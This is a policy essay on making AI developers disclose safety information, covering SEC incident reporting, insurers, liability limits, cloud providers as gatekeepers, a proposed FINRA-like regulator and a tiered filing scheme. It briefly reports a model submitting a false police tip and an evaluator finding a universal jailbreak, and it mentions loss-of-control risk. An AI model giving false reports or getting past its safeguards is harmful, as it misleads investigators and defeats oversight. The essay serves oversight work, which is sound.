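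Under one proposal, companies would also file AI incident reports. Incidents would then appear in a public, dated and searchable place, rather than deep in a long system card, and investors could sue over false statements. The SEC already has a similar rule for cyberattacks, which companies have had to report on Form 8-K since December 2023.

The main objection is that the cyberattack rule applies only to material incidents. Under a similar AI rule, a developer could omit any incident whose victims were unlikely to win a lawsuit, however badly they were hurt. In a small example of harm to outsiders mentioned by ABC News, Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. The tip could matter a great deal to a suspect or a victim's family, but it would probably have little effect on anyone's decision to hold Anthropic's shares.

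A rule could drop the materiality test. Congress did this for mines in 2010, after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. A listed company must file an 8-K when inspectors find an imminent danger at one of its mines, whether or not the danger is financially material. The same approach would work for AI incidents if the rule defined them clearly. It would still miss companies that don't report to the SEC, including many Chinese developers and any American one that stayed private.

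### What business customers pay for

Customers can punish a developer more directly than shareholders can, by buying from someone else. Developers that sell to businesses are more transparent, which suggests that these customers ask for information. Nobody seems to have measured how much more they will pay for a well-documented model, so the best evidence is the terms they negotiate.

Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend many of their paying customers against copyright claims over their models' output. A business that publishes AI-generated text could be sued, so it values a promise that the developer will pay. Like the warranties in Grossman's model, these promises protect only the buyer.

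Data protection fits the same pattern, since businesses care who keeps their files. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with customers' dislike of several other models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Nothing in this account suggests that customers left because of biological or cyber risks.

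A single customer gains little by paying for protection against risks that a model poses to the public. Suppose a hospital group spends $10 million a year on a model that might help someone start an epidemic. If it switches to a slightly worse but safer model, the first remains on sale to everyone else, and the hospitals face almost the same danger as before. They would bear some of the harm from an epidemic, but they have little reason to demand a discount on the riskier model.

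Some customers, however, penalise AI companies for limiting how people can use their models, as the US government, a very large buyer, did with Anthropic. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

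### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers should be good at pricing risk. They employ specialists to estimate losses, they can ask for documents the public never sees, and mistakes cost them money. If an insurer charged $20 million to cover a well-tested model and $60 million to cover one whose developer wouldn't share its test results, that developer could save up to $40 million by sharing them.

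Insurers are starting to price the risk of everyday AI errors. A few specialists now sell cover, sometimes after a technical assessment, for AI products that fail to perform as promised. These policies mostly protect companies that use or sell AI applications, and the losses are small enough for an insurer to spread across many customers.

General insurers have tended to exclude AI risk rather than price it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

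An exclusion makes the developer bear more of its own losses but gives it no reason to disclose. An insurer that excludes every AI claim treats developers the same whether or not they disclose. Similarly, a market maker that refused to quote any mining company would give mining companies no reason to disclose.

Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI risk because they have almost no history of large AI losses from which to calculate a premium, and because many losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 businesses for up to $50 million each. It can easily pay a handful of claims every year. But if all 5,000 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer could owe $250 billion.

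Catastrophes are even harder to insure. Anthropic warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover one, and that insurers might also lack the expertise. A company selling shares has no reason to exaggerate this problem, since doing so makes the shares less attractive.

### The limit on what a developer can lose

Without insurance, the developer can pay for the harm only up to the value of its own assets. Shareholders don't have to cover the rest, because *limited liability* caps their losses at what they paid for their shares. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

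This limits the share of a catastrophe's damage that investors can bear. If an uninsured company is worth *W* and causes damage *D* greater than *W*, its shareholders bear at most *W*/*D* of the damage. The table shows this maximum share for a developer worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic at its debut, and for a start-up worth $2 billion.

| Damage | Most that the large developer's shareholders could bear | Most that the start-up's shareholders could bear |
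|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 15% | 0.02% |

These are upper limits, and the real shares are probably much lower. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal used it along with textbooks and other software. Courts may also blame the criminal more than the developer. Victims also can't collect a developer's market value. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In a bankruptcy, victims could be competing with cloud companies for its remaining assets.

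The start-up's column weakens the case for exempting small developers from disclosure. A small company has less to lose from a catastrophe, so its investors have less reason to ask about one. SB 53 also requires it to disclose less to the public.

Human extinction is a special case, because investors would bear the full harm but still wouldn't demand a higher return for the risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilisation before the S-1 came out, and pricing such a risk is a real economic puzzle. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that Anthropic's models will kill everyone. Selling the shares and holding cash wouldn't help, because the cash would be worthless in the same event. The same is true of every other asset, so the risk gives investors no reason to prefer another asset to Anthropic's shares. They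 may want to save or invest less overall, but that would affect all assets, including the shares of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

Large pension funds face a milder version of this problem. They hold small stakes in almost everything, so an AI disaster that damaged other companies would hurt them too. But selling their Anthropic shares wouldn't protect the rest of their holdings, and they can't easily vote for more caution while founders are in control.

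### When disclosure worked without a market price

Disclosure can change behaviour even when the people at risk cannot charge for bearing that risk. The best evidence is Christensen and colleagues' 2017 study of mining companies that had to repeat their safety records in their financial reports. The 2010 law that required the 8-Ks also required this.

Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by SEC-reporting companies with other mines. After the change, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the SEC-reporting companies' mines relative to the others. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines really were taking more care. The researchers point to stock-market reactions as a likely mechanism, which would mean that pressure from investors caused much of the improvement. Executives may also have taken safety records more seriously once those records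 appeared in documents they had to sign.

Including existing mine-safety records in securities filings had a measurable effect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants AI incidents reported there too. But investors already had a financial interest in mine safety. Inspectors also produced the records, so companies could not choose what counted as a violation. AI developers, by contrast, usually test their own models and write up the results.

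The Toxics Release Inventory is closer to the AI case, because pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities must report how much they release each year, and the government publishes the figures. The law creating the inventory did not require anyone to release less.

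James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data were first published, in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Total reported releases dropped by close to half over the following decade.

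High emissions could mean future clean-up costs, lawsuits or tighter regulation, and journalists were more likely to write about the heaviest polluters. Investors were probably reacting to these risks rather than acting out of concern for the neighbours. But Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that house prices in Massachusetts did not respond significantly to the reported emissions. People who lived near a factory may already have known about the pollution, or may never have seen the figures.

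The reported drop also overstates what the inventory achieved. Other environmental rules became stricter in the same period, and companies estimated many of their own figures. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the large declines companies reported for lead and nitric acid did not appear in the readings.

The inventory had a major advantage over AI safety disclosure because it counts pounds of named chemicals. A newspaper could print a list of the state's ten worst polluters the day the figures came out. Nobody can rank AI developers this way from system cards, since developers run different tests on different versions of their models. Many factories could also cut their emissions fairly cheaply, by fixing leaks or replacing a solvent. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may have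 to delay a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and embarrassment alone is less likely to persuade it to do so.

So disclosure can work even when the thing disclosed has no price, but mostly through people who had reason to care about the company's future costs. In both cases, those people could compare companies using figures that meant the same thing at each one.

### Which harms carry a price

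Nobody has measured λ for AI, and a single value for a whole model would be misleading because different harms fall on different people. The ratings below are rough judgements based on who suffers each harm, whether they can make the developer pay, and how large the loss could be.

| Harm | Who suffers it | Likely priced share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or outages in a customer's business | The customer | High |
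| A leak of a customer's data | The customer and its clients | High |
| Copyright infringement | Authors and publishers | Fairly high |
| Injury to someone who relied on a chatbot | The user | Moderate |
| Fraud or hacking with the model's help | Strangers | Low |
| A biological attack with the model's help | The public | Very low |
| Loss of control that ends in human extinction | Everyone | Almost none |

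If these ratings are about right, developers will probably volunteer much more information about accuracy, privacy and the source of their data than about weapons or loss of control.

The copyright row also involves outsiders. Authors had no contract with the developers, and most of them probably owned no shares in one, but the law gave them a claim, and they could point to the books that a company had copied. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors. Customers and investors now have a reason to ask where a model's training data came from.

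Liability could move some other harms up the table in the same way. It would work best for fraud and hacking, where victims can often show what they lost and a large developer could afford to pay them. Investigators would need to be able to trace an attack to a particular model, which might require developers to keep records of how people use it. Liability can do much less about the harms in the last two rows, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns and there might be nobody left to sue.

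## Who could make silence costly for an AI developer

Customers, investors and insurers put little pressure on a developer over the worst harms, but a penalty for silence can make up for this if someone can impose it. In the OTC market, broker-dealers impose it under Rule 15c2-11. Nearly every issuer needs them, and they lose very little by dropping one tiny company. No business has quite the same position between AI developers and the public, though a few come fairly close.

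### Candidates for the broker's role

The table compares four possible gates. The comparison with brokers is an inference.

| Candidate | What it could withhold | Whom it reaches | Who would check the documents | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplaces and model-hosting sites | Listings, hosting, rented computing power | Developers that sell through clouds or rent servers | The host, or a regulator that tells hosts who has filed | Use its own data centres, or hosts abroad |
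| Government buyers | Contracts | Developers that want public-sector work | Procurement officials | Give up the contracts |
| Insurers | Liability cover | Developers whose customers, or the law, insist on cover | Underwriters | Go uninsured |
| Licensing body | Permission to release a model | Anyone who sells in the country | Its own testers | Release from abroad |

**Cloud providers** are the most like brokers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and run catalogues where businesses can buy access to many developers' models. Sites such as Hugging Face let people download model weights. None of them seems to require published safety results before listing a model. Hugging Face gives each model a page for a model card, which the developer can leave blank. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards and found that the sections on limitations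 and evaluation were among those developers filled in least often.

Cloud providers can also run checks, as brokers do. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon both offered it to customers within about ten days, and Microsoft said it had run its own safety tests first.

If only one cloud provider refused to host models from developers that hadn't filed, it would lose business to its competitors, so a rule would have to bind all providers. Cloud providers also have a conflict of interest, since Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google sells its own models. It would probably be safer for a regulator to decide which developers have filed, and for cloud providers only to check that decision.

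**Government buyers** already ask for some documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to get an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card from companies that sell them large language models. The purpose was to check for political bias, but agencies could ask for safety results in the same way. The money at stake varies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, while the Pentagon gave four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. A buyer can also use its leverage to push a developer to be less cautious, as the government did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses.

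**Insurers** can't block developers that are free to operate without cover. A law could make cover compulsory, as US law does for operators of nuclear power plants. Insurers would then have a reason to read the test results carefully, because their own money would be at risk, though only up to the policy limit. If no insurer would offer a policy, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

**A licensing body** would have the strongest control over market access, but the Trump administration has formally ruled one out. Its June 2026 executive order specifies that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Yet in the same month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Claims Journal's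 *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government can therefore already block a developer's access to the market, but it doesn't do so under a published rule, and disclosure doesn't reliably restore access.

A licensing system need not rely on government staff. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The plan that drew the most attention in 2026 also relied on a private body, but one that the industry would share.

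### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. Most firms that deal in securities with the public must join, and their fees fund it. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them, but they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that most broker-dealers can hardly operate without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion is a serious threat.

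Congress strengthened the SEC's powers in 1975, after gaps had appeared in the industry's self-regulation. The SEC can now change FINRA's rules and enforce federal law directly.

In the OTC market, FINRA regulates the brokers who quote companies' shares, and the companies are not members. A FINRA for AI would have developers as members, which is more like letting companies help write their own disclosure rules. A closer equivalent to FINRA would regulate cloud providers instead of developers.

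### The plan for an AI version

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed such a body in April 2026. The idea became much more prominent in July, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis called for a standards body with mostly industry funding, federal oversight and a board that includes independent experts and people from the open-source community.

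The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a developer would have to pass them to deploy a frontier model in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis would encourage developers to publish model cards, but the main requirement is to pass a test, and he doesn't say how much of the result the public would see.

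Defining the tier by capability avoids a weakness of SB 53, whose computation threshold can miss efficiently trained models. Hassabis expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. If so, developers would have some reason to want to be in the top tier, as OTC companies do. SB 53 gives developers no such reason.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed the idea, as did the heads of Block and Box. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful," and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct regulation. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day.

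Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version Claims Journal carried, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled what the tests would cover, who would pay, or what the SEC would do.

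The plan seems to have lost momentum since then. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By September, the Treasury's version of the body would have reported to a Treasury official (Gadinis, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Hassabis had hoped the new body would be working "before year-end" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), which now looks very unlikely. The three frontier AI bills in Congress would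 each put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead.

### The case for an industry body

The best argument for an industry body is that it could hire people who understand the models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. Hiring 200 of them would cost about $200 million a year. The industry could easily afford that, but it would be hard to get from Congress every year. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on computing providers, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

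Another advantage is speed, since developers know their own methods and could update the rules as models change. Thomas admits that, without pressure, it would be in the body's interest to write one adequate set of rules and stop. The supervising agency would therefore need the power to demand a rule by a deadline, and to write its own if the body's response was poor.

A private body could also be more independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court let presidents fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Presidents can't fire a private board, but its supervisor would still answer to the White House and would have to approve every rule.

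### Capture

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but argues that they must never be all of it. Steele worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, wants public oversight instead, with workers and civil society taking part.

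FINRA's record gives critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA gave nobody the label in its first year, though at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it. Both examples come from Kahn. More recently, FINRA has moved certain firms from inspections every four years to every six, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*.

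Thomas's main protection against capture is a board with more independent members than industry members. But FINRA's board already has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so this can't be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate them, a practice that damaged trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the standards and that industry money pay only for shared testing equipment.

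Industry capture would probably show up first in the minimum standard of disclosure. If five developers each publish a two-page summary of their biology tests, they have an obvious reason to vote for a rule that requires a two-page summary. They might also support a rule that costs them little but that a new competitor could barely afford. Every established developer could then meet the standard without disclosing anything new.

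### Constitutional limits

American courts restrict how much power Congress can give to a private body. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, a self-regulatory organisation's rules can't take effect without government approval, and some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to edit them. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by the law scholar Kevin Frazier. He thinks the government's lack of expertise and speed is a serious argument for delegating to private experts. But audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly, and he warns that its supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

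Courts have already limited FINRA's most important sanction, expulsion. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, before the SEC reviewed the decision. A broader challenge by Alpine failed in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), though the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. An AI body would face the same limit, and if a review took six months, a developer could replace the model before anyone blocked it.

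A president probably can't avoid these problems with an executive order, because the SEC's existing powers concern securities. Thomas thinks binding rules would need a new law. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

Disclosure laws can also be challenged as compelled speech, whoever enforces them. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court let states require businesses to give factual and uncontroversial information about their services. Courts have been stricter when a law makes a company take a position. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC couldn't make companies say their products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a label about minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2024 another appeals court blocked part of a California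 law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech.

xAI raised a compelled-speech argument against California's training-data law, and a developer could do the same against safety disclosure. A rule that asks for the names, dates and results of tests should be easier to defend than one that makes a developer declare its model dangerous. Blocking a hosting site from offering downloadable weights raises a harder question. Some courts have treated computer source code as speech, but it is unclear whether they would treat the billions of numbers in a model the same way.

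### Checking what developers file

If a gatekeeper checks only whether a document exists, it will receive worthless documents. Securities law deals with this partly through audits, in which an outside accountant examines the company's records, and partly through antifraud liability. SEC Rule 10b-5 bans false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities, and both the SEC and investors can sue.

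Antifraud law does less about silence. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can't sue under SEC Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, which is one that doesn't make any of the company's other statements misleading. Only people who bought or sold the securities can bring a private claim under Rule 10b-5. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, its shareholders could sue if it lied about a safety test and the share price later fell. Someone injured by the model could not use the rule unless they had also traded the shares.

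**Outside evaluators** are the closest equivalent to auditors in AI. Gadinis cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the model's safeguards in general) and published the result. A company can't get a clean audit opinion if it keeps the auditor away from its accounts, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, AI developers currently decide how much access each evaluator gets, usually under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time.

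California took a small step towards formal auditing with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The act, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set rules by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers may pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, though probably not if they expect to fail it.

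Auditors also need a standard to audit against. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had the state develop safety standards, but amendments in August removed this, according to the software industry group BSA. Gadinis regards a written standard as the main missing piece and offers accounting as the model. The accounting profession ran the international body that began writing accounting standards in 1973. The body became independent 28 years later, in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognise its rules otherwise, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Because the SEC got this reform by withholding recognition that the accountants wanted, the example supports gates as well as private standards.

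**Embedded inspectors** would see more than an evaluator who visits before a launch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could look at internal models, compare a system card with the original test results and ask employees about them. But inspectors who spend years in one company can become too sympathetic to it, so they would need to rotate between companies. The government would also have to find enough qualified people.

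**Consumer-protection law** already covers some false claims about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not the company has shareholders. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can obtain records that no system card includes, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

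The FTC's power to act against deceptive claims is a useful check, but it shares some of the weaknesses of securities law. A claim counts as deceptive only if it would affect consumers' decisions, and a customer who wants help with spreadsheets may not care about a false statement on biological weapons. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. And if only false statements carry legal risk, a developer's lawyers may advise it to make fewer statements. The FTC's power to order companies to file special reports on their business fits the problem better, and the agency can use it without accusing a company of anything.

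### A three-tier design

A hypothetical law could combine a gate with some of these checks. It would cover any developer whose model used more than 10^26 operations or scored above a set level on the regulator's own capability tests. Each developer would have to file at least a confidential quarterly report covering its strongest model (released or not), the safety evaluations it had run, their results, and any serious incidents. It could then choose how much to publish.

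| Tier | What the public sees | Who checks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | Framework, test results and a quarterly account of the strongest model | An outside auditor with full access, and the regulator | Cloud distribution and federal contracts |
| Reported | A list of tests and short results, with an executive's signature | The regulator | Cloud distribution |
| Confidential | The developer's name and a warning label | The regulator | Cloud distribution |
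| No filing | The developer's name on a public list | Nobody | None through US clouds after a 15-day grace period |

The regulator would tell cloud providers and hosting sites which developers had filed, much as OTC Markets Group announces that a company's information has lapsed. The cloud providers would not have to judge any model's safety. The filings should leave out details such as ways to defeat a safeguard, because spies would target the regulator's files. The Council on Foreign Relations raises a similar concern about any body with access to every company's unreleased models.

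**A large US developer** would almost certainly file. Suppose it earns $30 billion a year, a quarter of it through other companies' clouds, and the minimum filing costs $2 million a year. Losing cloud distribution would cost it about $20 million a day, so in under three hours it would lose more than a year of filing would cost.

The regulator might not dare to impose such a large penalty, since hospitals and banks that rely on the model would suffer too. It could start by blocking only new models and new customers. The gate would also be weaker against a developer with its own data centres and app, which could keep serving most users directly. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so the law would have to bar it from serving its own models too. A fine is still necessary for these companies.

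SB 53 already requires large developers to publish something, so few of them would need the gate to make them do it. But if the new law preempted SB 53, a developer that now publishes its results could move to the confidential tier. Evidence from the Pink Sheets suggests that a warning label alone wouldn't stop many developers from doing this. To prevent it, Congress would have to leave the state laws in place or put large developers in the Reported tier by default.

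A start-up below SB 53's revenue threshold would change its behaviour the most. Suppose it has $100 million in revenue, nearly all of it through cloud providers. It could not survive without them, and $2 million is only 2% of its revenue. It now has to publish only a few product facts, so the government would learn a great deal from even a confidential filing. Its customers would learn less, unless enough of them avoided products with the warning label to make publishing worthwhile for the start-up.

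A start-up that keeps its model in-house and sells nothing would not be hurt if cloud providers refused to distribute the model. To affect this company, the restriction would also have to cover rented computing power, and providers would need to know which customers were training very large models. The Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for foreign customers in January 2024, so the idea isn't far-fetched, but providers would have to monitor their customers more closely than many would like.

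**A foreign developer of downloadable models** might ignore the law. If a Chinese company gives its weights away and earns nothing from American clouds, it would lose less by being dropped from those clouds than by filing. The gate could stop US clouds from running the model for businesses, and Thomas thinks business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. This is plausible for ordinary failures, but someone who wanted help with a biological weapon, the kind of user regulators worry about most, could download the weights from a site abroad and run them privately.

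Somebody else could file in the developer's place, just as brokers can arrange US trading in a foreign company's shares without its help. A cloud provider that expected to earn $50 million from a downloadable model could easily pay for tests costing $2 million. Thomas proposes a public register of models that have passed, with the government paying for the tests so that they aren't repeated. Businesses would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened a model's safeguards. Testers can examine downloadable weights without the developer's permission, so its silence matters less than it would for a closed model. But testers couldn't learn how the company trained the model or what incidents it had hidden, and they could start only after the weights were public.

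Google and Thomas favour an eventual system in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. That would require American regulators to trust Chinese test results, and leading Chinese companies have rarely published any.
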